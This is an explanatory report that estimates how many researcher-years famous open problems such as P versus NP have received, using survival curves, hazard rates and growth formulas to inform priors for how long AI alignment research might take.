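# Estimating the researcher-years spent on hard problems, and what they imply for AI alignment

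## What is a researcher-year, and why count them?

A researcher-year is the amount of research that one person does in one year of full-time work. Two people who each spend half their working time on a problem put in one researcher-year every year. Someone who spends one day a week on it needs five years to put in as much. Governments use the unit to measure how much research goes on in a country. It can also measure how much work people did on a problem before somebody solved it, or how much they have done so far on a problem that remains unsolved.

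People usually cite a hard problem's age, but age can be a poor guide to how much work the problem has received. Suppose two mathematical problems are both fifty years old. Two people have worked half-time on the neglected problem for the whole period, which makes 2 × 0.5 × 50 = 50 researcher-years. On the popular problem, 500 people have worked full-time, which makes 500 × 1 × 50 = 25,000. The popular problem has therefore received 500 times as much work, and if its 500 researchers all switched to the neglected one, they would match all previous work on it in about five weeks.

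So fifty years without a solution is little evidence that a problem is hard unless many researchers worked on it during that time.

### Headcount and full-time equivalent

The official way of counting comes from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook for research and development statistics published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD published the first edition in 1963, and statisticians now use the manual worldwide. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, the documentation for a United Nations indicator of researchers per million inhabitants, adopts the manual's definitions word for word.

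Under those definitions, researchers are professionals "engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". A researcher's full-time equivalent (FTE) is the hours they actually spent on research in some period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours people conventionally work in that period. A lecturer whose contract assumes 1,700 hours a year and who spends 680 of them on research counts as 0.4 FTE. Ten such lecturers count as 4 FTE, and over ten years they would put in 40 researcher-years.

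A headcount of the same department would give ten, because it includes everyone who contributes, whatever share of their time they give. The OECD recommends collecting both figures, because counting only people whose main job is research misses the work of everyone who does it on the side, while counting everybody who does any research gives a total that is far too high. Headcounts also count people twice when they hold posts at two institutions. FTE is the better measure of the size of the effort.

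Some of the manual's conventions matter more for hard problems than they do for national statistics:

- No person can exceed one FTE in a year. A mathematician who thinks about one conjecture every waking hour counts the same as a colleague who goes home at five.
- People who spend less than a tenth of their working time on research, or about twenty days a year, drop out of the totals. Statisticians have a sensible reason for this, since tiny contributions would inflate headcounts. But suppose someone applied the same cut-off to a single famous conjecture that 2,000 mathematicians each think about for 5% of their time. That is 100 researcher-years every year, and the cut-off would remove all of it.
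- What makes someone a researcher is the work they do, whatever their job title or degree. Doctoral students who do paid research count, and technicians go into a separate category.

The unit also isn't adjusted for talent, so a year from a new doctoral student counts the same as a year from the best person in the field. Some people would like to weight the years by quality, but there is no agreed set of weights, so the unweighted unit remains the usual one.

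None of these statistics cover individual problems. Universities know roughly how much time their staff spend on research, but mathematicians do not record how much time they spend on each conjecture. Anyone who wants a total for one problem has to estimate how many people worked in the field, what share of their time went to that problem and for how long, and then multiply. The official regional totals are also partly estimated. Where a country has supplied only headcounts, UNESCO may estimate its FTE from them, and where a country has supplied no data, UNESCO uses the regional average.

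### Survival curves, hazard rates and half-lives

The vocabulary for how long things last comes from insurance and engineering. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards institute, traces the theory to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers who needed to set profitable rates. Engineers now apply it to machine parts. It also applies to open problems if we say that a problem "fails" when somebody solves it and "survives" while it stays open.

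A survival curve gives the fraction of a group still surviving at each age. For problems, that is the fraction still open ten years after being posed, twenty years after, and so on. The hazard rate is the chance that a problem that is still open will be solved in the next unit of time. For machine parts, NIST suggests estimating this rate by dividing the number that fail during a month by the number that were working when the month began.

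Suppose mathematicians pose 100 problems in the same year, each with a hazard rate of 20% per decade. After ten years, 80 are still open. Mathematicians solve 20% of those in the next decade, which leaves 64, and after thirty years about 51 remain. The half-life, which is the time it takes to solve half the problems, is about 31 years. In general, if the hazard rate is constant and a fraction *q* of the problems is still open after time *t*, the fraction still open falls to *p* after time *t* × ln(*p*)/ln(*q*). With *q* = 0.8, *t* = 10 years and *p* = 0.5, this gives 31 years.

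Under a constant hazard rate, an open problem's chance of being solved in the next year doesn't depend on how long it has been open. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains this with radioactive atoms, which have the same chance of decaying at any moment however long they have lasted. The half-life is then the median remaining lifetime from any starting point. If the 100 problems behave this way, one that has been open for 31 years has an even chance of staying open for another 31, the same chance it had of lasting 31 years when it was first posed.

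Real problems surely vary, though, and a mixed group behaves differently from a uniform one. Suppose 50 of the 100 problems are beyond any existing method and have a hazard rate of zero, while the other 50 have a rate of 40% per decade. In the first decade, 20 problems are solved, just as before. After that, the number solved per decade differs between the mixed group and the uniform one.

| Years since posed | Still open, all alike | Hazard over the next decade | Still open, mixed | Hazard over the next decade |
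|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 100 | 20% |
| 10 | 80 | 20% | 80 | 15% |
| 20 | 64 | 20% | 68 | 11% |
| 30 | 51 | 20% | 61 | 7% |

In the mixed group, the hazard rate drops steadily even though no problem becomes harder, because the easier problems are solved first and the impossible ones remain. The group has no half-life because the number of unsolved problems never falls to 50.

A recent case shows how easy this mistake is to make. Ord (2025) suggested that each AI agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a constant chance of failing per minute of the time a human would need for the task. In 2026 he concluded instead that the rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that we cannot tell which is right from curves of the usual shape. The apparent decline could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant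 hazard rate, and it is even compatible with rates that rise within every task. Ord had warned of the mixture effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao argues that it would help to run the same agent on the same task several times and see how often the runs agree, though even that rests on assumptions about the runs and the tasks. Open problems don't allow this, because once somebody proves a conjecture, nobody can rerun the attempt without the result being known.

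Two further difficulties from engineering also apply to open problems. One is censoring, which means that observation ends before every member of the group has failed. A conjecture that has been open for 160 years has a lifetime of at least 160 years. Leaving such cases out would make problems look quicker to solve than they are. The other is a shortage of events. The precision of an estimated hazard rate depends on the number of failures observed and hardly at all on the size of the group. In NIST's example, a test in which 5 of 10 parts fail is more informative than a test of 1,000 parts with only 2 failures. A long list of famous problems, only a handful of them solved, is closer to the test with 1,000 parts.

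### Priors

A forecast starts from a prior, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes as the set of credences (degrees of belief, as numbers between 0 and 1) that a person holds before getting new evidence. When the evidence arrives, the person sets their credence in everything it rules out to zero and scales up the rest so that the total is 1 again.

For example, a problem picked at random from the mixed group of 100 has a 50% prior probability of being out of reach before anyone has tried it. If it is still open ten years later, it must be one of the 80 left after 20 were solved in the first decade. Of those 80, 50 are out of reach, so the credence that this one is out of reach should rise to 50/80, or about 63%. The chance of a solution in the next decade is now 15%, the hazard rate in the table.

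Now suppose that nobody worked on the problem during those ten years. An easy problem would still be open, and so would an impossible one, so the credence should stay at 50%. The same ten years pass whether or not anyone works on the problem, so the difference in credence comes entirely from the work. This is the basic reason to state a prior in researcher-years.

The rule for updating doesn't specify which prior to start with, and philosophers disagree about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians allow any prior whose probabilities are consistent with each other, while objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, which roughly means spreading credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Neither view helps much in estimating how long a particular research problem will take. In practice, forecasters tend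 to look at how often, and how quickly, similar problems were solved.

### AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what the people responsible for them intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people checking their work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the development of trustworthy systems into defining a system's purpose, building the system, and verifying that it works as specified. Alignment research contributes to all three.

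Alignment is a young field, with no agreed test for when the problem is solved and no solved earlier version whose timing could serve as a guide. People who forecast its progress therefore look to the history of other hard problems, such as famous conjectures and long engineering efforts. These are imperfect stand-ins, but the dates are on record for many of them. If most of them took many decades, a forecaster might conclude that alignment will too.

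That conclusion depends on why the old problems took decades. If they took so long mainly because few people worked on them, a fast-growing field might solve its problems in less time.

Counting researcher-years would make problems comparable if adding researchers sped up their solution the way heat speeds up the failure of some electronic parts. Engineers who cannot wait years for a part to fail run it hotter, and in some cases it fails in the same way, only sooner. NIST calls this "true acceleration", meaning that the higher stress is equivalent to multiplying time by a constant. If research worked like that, 500 people would do in one year what would take one person 500 years, and the neglected problem and the popular problem would have the same survival curve when plotted in researcher-years.

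There are good reasons to doubt that researchers and years are fully interchangeable. Some work consists of steps that must be done in order, and extra people cannot shorten the sequence. Researchers who do not know of each other's work repeat it. A problem may also need a tool that people in another field have yet to invent, and adding specialists in the problem itself does little to speed that up. The engineers face a similar limit. Different types of failure generally respond differently to stress, so they may learn little about the others from a test that speeds up one type by a known factor.

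People also tend to move into a field when it starts to look promising, so a field may grow just before a breakthrough because the breakthrough was already close. A historian who looked only at the number of researchers and the breakthrough would give the researchers too much credit.

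## How long do famous conjectures stay open in calendar years?

Attempts to estimate statistically how long famous conjectures stay open began with a single problem, P versus NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve efficiently, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check efficiently. For example, it is easy to check that everyone in a group knows everyone else, but nobody knows an efficient way to find such a group of a given size in a large social network. P versus NP asks whether every problem in NP is also in P. Stephen Cook stated it precisely in 1971, and whoever settles it will receive $1 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021).

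Most researchers expect that P does not equal NP. To prove that, they would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including bizarre ones that don't search at all. A complexity theorist wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026) that the field has no viable approach and that a proof was unlikely in the author's lifetime, whether from people or machines.

### An estimate from 18 solved problems

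In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that P versus NP had roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. According to Hisano and Sornette (2012), *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Arbesman and Courtland took 18 solved problems, worked out how long each had stayed open, and plotted the share solved by each age. If P versus NP is dated from 1971, it would be 53 years old in 2024, so a 50% chance would mean that about half of the 18 problems were solved within 53 years.

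Readers soon objected that Arbesman and Courtland's sample contained only solved problems. This is the censoring problem again, since leaving out problems that are still open makes the typical wait look too short.

A letter by Bolton in *New Scientist* in February 2011 made a different objection. A single curve for problems from different centuries assumes that the process of solving them has stayed the same, but there are now far more mathematicians, and they have computers and more earlier results to draw on.

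A third difficulty is that P versus NP had already been open for 39 years by 2010, whereas some of the 18 problems were presumably solved in their first few decades. Those cases don't help estimate the chances of solving a problem that has already been open that long.

### Hisano and Sornette's 144 conjectures

Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette, of ETH Zurich, tried to do better with more data. They started with Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and looked up when each was stated and when, if ever, it was proved or refuted. They dropped 16 with unclear dates, leaving 144, of which 60 had been resolved by January 2012 and 84 were still open.

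They then fitted growth curves to the list, mostly over 1850 to 2000. The number of conjectures posed grew by about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years. World population, their stand-in for the number of mathematicians, grew by about 1.8% a year, and they took the similar rates as a sign that each mathematician poses new conjectures at a roughly steady rate. Solutions grew faster, at about 3.5% a year. If an open conjecture's chance of being solved each year stayed constant, solutions should eventually grow at the same pace as conjectures. The faster growth could mean this chance has been rising, though 60 solutions is a small sample for establishing a trend, and people may remember recent solutions better.

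Growth in the number of conjectures also distorts the waiting times. When most conjectures are recent, few have had time to stay open for centuries, so long waits are rare in the data however hard the problems are. Hisano and Sornette show that if the number of conjectures grows by 2% a year, the number of recorded waits must fall with length at least as fast as an exponential curve with a rate of 0.02 a year. They plot this curve as a limit, not as an estimate of how fast mathematicians solve conjectures.

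To estimate the actual solution rate, they used simulation:

1. Generate artificial conjectures at random dates, with the number per year growing by 2%.
2. Give each conjecture a waiting time from some candidate distribution.
3. Adjust the distribution until the artificial list resembles the real one, both in its waiting times and in its ratio of solved to open conjectures.

For this step they removed every waiting time under 20 years, because they believed the list omitted many conjectures that mathematicians had solved quickly. This left 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. The best-fitting constant hazard was 0.01 a year, which means each open conjecture had a 1% chance of being solved each year. That corresponds to an average wait of 100 years.

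A short calculation gives almost the same answer. If the hazard rate is constant and the number of conjectures grows by 2% a year, the ratio of solved to open conjectures settles at the hazard rate divided by 0.02. Without the short waits, 42 conjectures are solved and 80 are open, so the hazard rate is 0.02 × 42/80, or about 0.0105. The full list of 60 solved and 84 open gives 0.0143, which is an average wait of 70 years. Dropping the short waits shouldn't change the estimate if the hazard rate is constant, but it does here because 18 of the 22 dropped conjectures were solved. So either new conjectures have a better chance of being solved than old ones, or the list is too patchy to tell.

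The choice of distribution matters even more. Hisano and Sornette also fitted three curves whose hazard rate changes with age, and found no significant difference in how well the four matched the data. They preferred the constant hazard mainly because it is the simplest. But the four sets of fitted parameters have very different implications:

| Distribution | Median wait | Mean wait | Chance that a 100-year-old conjecture stays open for another 50 years |
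|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (constant hazard) | 69 years | 100 years | 61% |
| Lognormal | 67 years | 137 years | 68% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 60 years | 72 years | 33% |
| Burr type III | 15 years | infinite | 84% |

The 15-year median isn't very reliable, since it falls in the range that Hisano and Sornette removed before fitting. The spread in the last column is more worrying, because the forecast for a century-old conjecture ranges from 33% to 84% across four statistically indistinguishable curves.

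Hisano and Sornette judged that the data are too few, and the conditions of mathematical work have changed too much, to support any meaningful conclusion. They also said they "cannot really reject" a constant rate of 0.01, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the rate is 0.01. The title of the journal version, *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (2013), reflects these doubts.

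### The 41% figure for P versus NP

Despite this, the 2012 paper ends with a best guess that P versus NP had a 41% chance of being solved by 2024. Hisano and Sornette say they combined the rate of 0.01 a year with the growth in the number of mathematicians. They thought the result showed that Arbesman and Courtland's 50% was rather optimistic but of the right order of magnitude.

Growth in the rate appears to have played no part. At a constant rate of 0.01 per year, the chance of a solution within the 53 years from 1971 to 2024 is 1 − exp(−0.01 × 53), or 41%. If the rate had been 0.01 in 1971 and grown by 1.8% a year with world population, the chance would be about 59%.

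More importantly, 41% is the wrong probability for a forecast made in 2012, because it is the chance of a solution by 2024 as estimated in 1971. By 2012, 41 years had passed without a solution, and under a constant hazard those years don't affect the chance of a later one. Only the 12 years from 2012 to 2024 count, which gives a probability of 1 − exp(−0.01 × 12), or 11%. From the end of 2010, when Arbesman and Courtland made their forecast, it would have been 13%.

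The year 2024 passed without a solution. This is weak evidence against a forecast of 50%, since events given a 50% chance should fail to happen half the time, and no evidence against a forecast of 11%.

### The AI Impacts survival curve

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made its own list of conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated it in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. Bergal was interested in the mathematical record because it could inform a prior for how long open theoretical problems in AI will take, if they resemble those in mathematics.

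The group used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard way to draw a survival curve when some members of the sample are still surviving. Each time a conjecture is solved, the curve drops by a fraction of its current height, equal to one divided by the number of conjectures that had reached the same age unsolved. A conjecture that is still open at age 60 counts as a survivor up to that age and then drops out of the calculation, so nobody has to guess when it will be solved.

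In an example with five conjectures, mathematicians solved three after 10, 40 and 100 years, and the other two are still open after 20 and 60 years. All five reached age 10 and one was solved then, so the curve showing the share still open drops to 80%. Only three reached age 40, since one had been solved and another is just 20 years old. One of those three was solved at that age, so the curve drops by a third, to 53%. Only one conjecture reached age 100, and it was solved then, so the curve drops to zero. Using only the three solved conjectures would have put the share still open after 40 years at 33%.

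The example also shows that a single conjecture can take the right-hand end of such a curve from 53% to zero. The same thing happened in the AI Impacts data at 750 years, and Bergal left that point out of the exponential fit because the spreadsheet function couldn't handle a zero. Bergal also warns that the later part of the curve has few data points. The fit weights every point equally, so this sparse part influences the 117-year figure more than it should.

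This result implies longer waits than Hisano and Sornette's, although Bergal rounds the half-life to "about 100 years" and they found an average wait of 100 years. Under a constant hazard, a few very long waits pull the mean above the half-life, which is the mean multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69. Hisano and Sornette's mean of 100 years is therefore equivalent to a half-life of 69 years, while a half-life of 117 years is equivalent to a mean of 169 years and a hazard of about 0.6% a year. The calculation that gave 41% for P versus NP gives 27% with the AI Impacts curve. Both groups took their conjectures from Wikipedia, so this gap is some indication of how much the answer depends on dates, inclusion rules and fitting methods.

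Both lists are subject to selection bias. Conjectures that are resolved quickly rarely become famous, which makes the typical wait look too long. Bergal adds that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually solved it, which would shorten the estimate.

### Does a problem's age predict its remaining life?

Under a constant hazard, how long a problem has been open doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to stay open. A rule by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott implies instead that the older something is, the longer it will probably continue to last.

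Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, describes how Gott came up with his method at the Berlin Wall in 1969. Gott assumed there was nothing special about the moment of his visit, so it was equally likely to fall at any point in the Wall's existence. That gave a 50% chance that he was visiting during the middle half, after the first quarter of the Wall's life and before the last. At the start of that period the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. The Wall was eight years old, so Gott gave it an even chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

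By the same reasoning, something that has lasted *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *y*) chance of lasting at least another *y* years. A ten-year-old conjecture has a 50% chance of staying open for another ten years, and a 300-year-old conjecture has a 97% chance. If conjectures instead had a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, both would have a 90% chance of staying open for another ten years.

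Lipton (2019) describes this conflict in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, a blog post written with Ken Regan. Under Gott's rule, anything has a 75% chance of lasting at least another third of its present age. For an 87-year-old conjecture, that is another 29 years, and a 1% annual hazard gives about the same chance (0.99²⁹). For older conjectures, the gap between the two rules grows with age. Lipton and Regan put a 100-year-old conjecture's chance of lasting another 50 years at 66.7% under Gott's rule and 36.4% under Hisano and Sornette's model.

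The 36.4% figure isn't what the model implies. It uses a hazard of 2% a year, which Lipton and Regan took from the curve that Hisano and Sornette drew as a limit. The fitted rate of 1% gives about 61%, which differs from Gott's rule by only about six percentage points for a 100-year-old conjecture. The two conflict seriously only for much older conjectures. For a 300-year-old conjecture, Gott's rule gives an 86% chance of staying open another 50 years, while the model still gives about 61%.

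Gott's argument depends on the assumption that we encounter a problem at a random moment in its lifetime. Lipton and Regan's own histories with P versus NP, which is still open, show how badly that assumption can fail. Regan learned of the problem in 1979, eight years after it was published, so by Gott's reasoning he should have been 75% confident of a solution by 2003. Lipton heard of it within months of publication and should have expected a solution very soon. Neither man encountered it at a random moment, because people who work in a field hear about its problems early.

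Caves's second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), makes a more fundamental criticism. He accepts that a version of Gott's rule follows from assuming that we observe something at a random moment in its lifetime, but argues that this version doesn't let anyone use a particular thing's age to predict how long it will last.

Conjectures with a constant hazard illustrate the difference. Suppose that mathematicians pose new conjectures at a steady pace, that each open conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved each year, and that someone picks an open one at random. Before they look up its age, there is a 50% chance that its remaining life will be between a third of its age and three times its age, as Gott's rule implies. If they then find that the conjecture is ten years old, the chance is 23%. At 100 years it is 67%, and at 300 years it is 37%. These differences average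 out over all open conjectures, so Gott's rule can be correct for the group even though a conjecture's age doesn't affect its chance of being solved.

A problem's age predicts how much longer it will stay open when problems differ in difficulty, as they did in the mixed group of 100. This is a reason to expect old conjectures to stay open longer than they would under a constant hazard. But Gott's formula is only one of many ways the hazard could fall with age, and the 144 conjectures are too few to show which is right.

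### Testing the forecasts on new solutions

Choosing a list of conjectures first and then waiting to see which are solved avoids some of these problems, because a later solution can't be the reason a conjecture is on the list. Sempere (2023), in *Measure is unceasing*, compiled 206 conjectures with the years in which they were posed, and plans to check after a few years whether forecasts based only on the conjectures' ages were about right. The forecasts use Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a conjecture that has been open for *N* years a 1/(*N* + 2) chance of being solved in the next year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that this is almost the same as Gott's rule, which gives a chance of about 1/*N*.

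Such a test may no longer measure how fast people solve conjectures. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when one set of polynomials can undo another that had been open since 1939. Every rate in this section comes from a period when people did essentially all of the work. If AI systems now do much of it, those rates could be far too low.

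One solution doesn't show that this has happened. With 84 open conjectures and a 1% annual hazard, we would expect 0.84 solutions a year anyway. If solutions are independent, the chance of four or more in a single year is about 1%, so a few years like that would be strong evidence that the old rate no longer holds.

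## How are calendar years converted into researcher-years?

A survival curve in calendar years treats 1850 and 2020 as equal chances to solve a problem, even though far more people did mathematics in 2020. To correct for this, we multiply the number of researchers in the field each year by the attention share (the fraction of the field's research time that goes to this problem). The sum of these products over every year since somebody posed the problem is its cumulative effort in researcher-years.

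Nobody has these numbers for every year of a long-lived problem, so a convenient shortcut is to assume that the field grew at a steady rate *g* and that the attention share stayed constant.

Suppose that a field has 1,000 full-time researchers today, that it has grown by 4% a year, and that its members have always given 1% of their research time to some conjecture. This year they put in 10 researcher-years. Ten years ago they put in 10 × exp(−0.04 × 10), or 6.7, and fifty years ago only 1.4. Adding up this shrinking series over the *T* years since the conjecture was new gives:

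cumulative effort = (today's researchers × attention share ÷ *g*) × (1 − exp(−*gT*))

For a 55-year-old conjecture, that is (10 ÷ 0.04) × (1 − exp(−2.2)), or 222 researcher-years. Multiplying the current 10 by 55 would give 550.

As *T* increases, the second bracket approaches 1, so the total cannot exceed the current annual effort divided by *g*. At 4% growth, that limit is 25 years of work at the current rate, however old the problem is. The table shows past work as years of work at the current rate.

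| Age of the problem | No growth | 2% growth | 4% growth | 6% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 years | 55 | 33 | 22 | 16 |
| 167 years | 167 | 48 | 25 | 17 |
| 358 years | 358 | 50 | 25 | 17 |

If equal numbers of people work on a 358-year-old problem and a 55-year-old problem today, and the work on both has grown by 4% a year, the older problem has received only about 12% more work in total.

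In the formula, *g* is the growth of work on the problem itself. It equals the growth of the field only if the attention share stayed constant, and for most problems nobody knows whether it did.

### Most of the work is recent

The work of the last *s* years comes from the same formula with *s* in place of *T*. Dividing it by the total gives the share of all effort that falls in those years:

share = (1 − exp(−*gs*)) ÷ (1 − exp(−*gT*))

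Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. It stayed open for 358 years, from 1637 until Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995. If the amount of work done on it each year grew by 2% annually, 63% of the total came in the last 50 years, or 14% of the calendar time. At 4% growth, the share from those 50 years would be 86%.

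Most of the work on younger problems is also recent. P versus NP is 55 years old, and if the number of researchers working on it grew 5% a year, two-thirds of the work came in the last 20 years.

Real fields don't grow steadily, but actual counts still show most of the work falling in recent decades. In *Patterns of Collaboration in Mathematical Research*, Grossman (2002) counted, for each decade, the people with at least one publication in Mathematical Reviews, a catalogue of the mathematical literature. There were 10,000 in the 1940s, 24,000 in the 1950s, 51,000 in the 1960s, 97,000 in the 1970s, 144,000 in the 1980s and 192,000 in the 1990s. If they all did equal amounts of work, 65% of the work of those six decades fell in the last two. Steady growth at Grossman's average of 6% a year would put 72% there. The steady-growth figure is higher because actual growth slowed, from about 9% a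 year between the first two decades to about 3% between the last two.

### How fast has research grown?

The best-known claim about the growth of science, made by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, is that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. According to the foreword of *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the claim appears on the first page of his book. Price added that young scientists could expect most of the scientific work ever done to happen during their careers.

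Both statements follow from the share formula. When Price wrote, the number of scientists was doubling about every 15 years, or growing 4.6% a year. If people live for another 50 years after they become scientists, the share still alive is 1 − exp(−0.046 × 50), or 90%. If the number of scientists had always doubled every 15 years, the share would also have been 90% in 1800.

In *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, Gastfriend checked the claim in the title using doctorates from the US, the UK, Australia, India and China. He assumed scientists get their doctorate at 27 and die at 80, so everyone who graduated from 1959 to 2012 counted as alive and everyone who graduated earlier as dead. This gave exactly 90%, with the number of new doctorates doubling every 18 years since 1961.

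The figure is a bit less precise than it looks. For most of the countries he had data only from 1999 onwards, so he extended it in a straight line back to the first doctorate. He argues that this matters little, because those countries awarded few doctorates in 1999 compared with the US. The count also leaves out everyone before 1900 and every scientist without a doctorate, which probably makes the share still living look too high. Still, the error would have to be quite large for the true share to fall outside Price's range of 80 to 90%.

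Price knew that the growth couldn't last, and warned that it would eventually produce two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog (quoted in Today in Science History). The physicist David Goodstein wrote in *The Big Crunch* (1994) that exponential growth had ended about 25 years earlier. Gastfriend's figures support this for the US, where the number of new doctorates levelled off after 1971, but growth in China made up for the slowdown.

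Counts of papers generally grow faster than counts of people. In *Big Science*, Wang and Barabási (2021) repeat Price's claim and give a doubling time of 12 years for the scientific literature, and Gastfriend cites an estimate of nine years for the second half of the twentieth century. Papers are a poor guide to effort, though. According to *The strain on scientific publishing*, the number of indexed articles rose by about 47% between 2016 and 2022, while the number of practising scientists grew little, if at all. Measuring effort by those articles would suggest that research grew by more than 6% a year, when scientists were mostly publishing more papers each.

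For mathematics before 1940, paper counts may be the only data available for estimating researcher-years. FIZ Karlsruhe's *A Focus on Mathematics* reports about 1,000 articles in 1870 and about 3,000 in 1900, which is growth of 3.7% a year.

Recent growth in the number of mathematicians is hard to estimate. In *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics*, Agustín-Aquino (2026) drew random author numbers from MathSciNet, the online version of Mathematical Reviews, until he had 401 valid profiles. He estimated that the database now lists 521,000 authors, up from 334,000 in 2005, or growth of about 2% a year. But the American Mathematical Society's *MathSciNet by the Numbers* (2012) gave a total of 625,662, which is already higher than his estimate.

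The figure of 521,000 may be too low because Agustín-Aquino drew from a range of 899,000 numbers and would have missed any newer authors with numbers outside it. His own hit rate also suggests this, since 343 of his first 500 numbers were valid, which implies about 617,000 profiles inside the range alone. The number of authors would have had to grow about 5% a year to go from Grossman's 337,000 at the end of the 1990s to 625,662 in 2012. Both totals include people who have retired or died, so neither measures the current workforce.

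| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics articles (FIZ Karlsruhe) | 1870 to 1900 | 3.7% |
| People publishing mathematics (Grossman) | 1940s to 1990s | 6% |
| People publishing mathematics (Grossman) | 1970s to 1990s | 3.5% |
| New doctorates, five countries (Gastfriend) | since 1961 | 3.9% |
| All authors ever listed in MathSciNet | since about 2000 | 2% to 5% |

A range of 2% to 6%, with a central figure of 4%, covers all of these. It also includes economists' estimate of 4.3% a year for US research effort, but the 1.8% growth in world population that Hisano and Sornette used as a stand-in is slightly below it.

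### How much work has gone into P versus NP?

To apply the formula to P versus NP, we need the number of people in the field today, the fraction of their time they spend on research, the attention share, and the growth rate. We have data for only some of these.

This report's central estimate of the number of people who do mathematics is 70,000, the geometric mean of a low figure and a high one. The low figure is 27,000. According to Research Information's *A service for mathematicians, by mathematicians*, over 27,000 researchers write reviews for Mathematical Reviews. Most are presumably active, but many active mathematicians never review. The high figure is 180,000, the top of the scale on which EMS Magazine (2023) charts the number of authors who publish mathematics each year. Many of those authors hardly count as mathematicians. In Grossman's data, 42.7% of everyone who ever published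 had written only one paper.

There is no census of complexity theorists, so their share of researchers has to be estimated from a proxy, computer science. In Agustín-Aquino's sample, computer science was the main area of 24 out of 401 authors (5.99%), and sampling error alone means the true share could be between 3.7% and 8.3%. The proxy is loose at best, because most computer scientists don't study complexity and some complexity theorists would be listed under combinatorics or logic.

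**Time for research.** Academics also teach and do administrative work, so statistical offices usually ask them how they divide their hours. The share left for research depends on the job. A lecturer with a heavy teaching load may have a day a week, while a doctoral student may have nearly the whole week. The estimate assumes 40%, or 680 hours of a 1,700-hour working year, with a range of 20% to 60%.

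The **attention share** is a guess. If only deliberate attempts to settle the question count, 0.5% of the field's research time seems generous enough. The share might be 2% if we also count work that people do mainly because it might lead to a proof, such as showing that certain restricted kinds of circuit can't solve certain problems. It might be 10% if we count all of complexity theory, since any of it could turn out to help.

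With the central values, the field puts in 70,000 × 0.06 × 0.4 × 0.02, or about 34 researcher-years a year. At 4% growth, 55 years of work equals 22 years at the current rate, so the total is about 750 researcher-years. The last column of the table shows how this total changes when one input varies and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Range of totals (researcher-years) |
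|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active mathematicians | 27,000 | 70,000 | 180,000 | 290 to 1,900 |
| Share in computer science | 3.7% | 6% | 8.3% | 460 to 1,030 |
| Time spent on research | 20% | 40% | 60% | 370 to 1,120 |
| Attention share | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 190 to 3,700 |
| Growth rate | 2% | 4% | 6% | 540 to 1,120 |

Faster growth makes the total smaller, because it means that fewer people worked on the problem in the past.

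Choosing every input to minimize the total gives 16 researcher-years, and choosing every input to maximize it gives 30,000. Neither is believable, because each would require five errors in the same direction. If the errors are independent, we can combine them on a logarithmic scale by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a range of roughly 100 to 5,000 researcher-years.

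The attention share accounts for about 60% of the combined uncertainty, measured by those squares, so better counts of mathematicians would help only a little. A survey asking complexity theorists how they spend their time, together with an agreed definition of work on P versus NP, would help more.

Even the central estimate averages only 14 people working full-time since 1971, which is small for such a famous problem. The steady-growth assumption may make it too high, because theoretical computer science was tiny in 1971 and has probably grown faster than mathematics as a whole. But the estimate is too low if the first generation spent a larger share of its time on the problem than researchers do now.

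### Is P versus NP still open?

P versus NP is still unsolved as of early December 2026. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports claimed solutions to two other problems with million-dollar prizes, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. It mentions no claimed solution to P versus NP.

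On 23 November, however, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP does not equal VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. Under the conjecture, no circuit built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent unless the circuit's size grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Researchers have regarded this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

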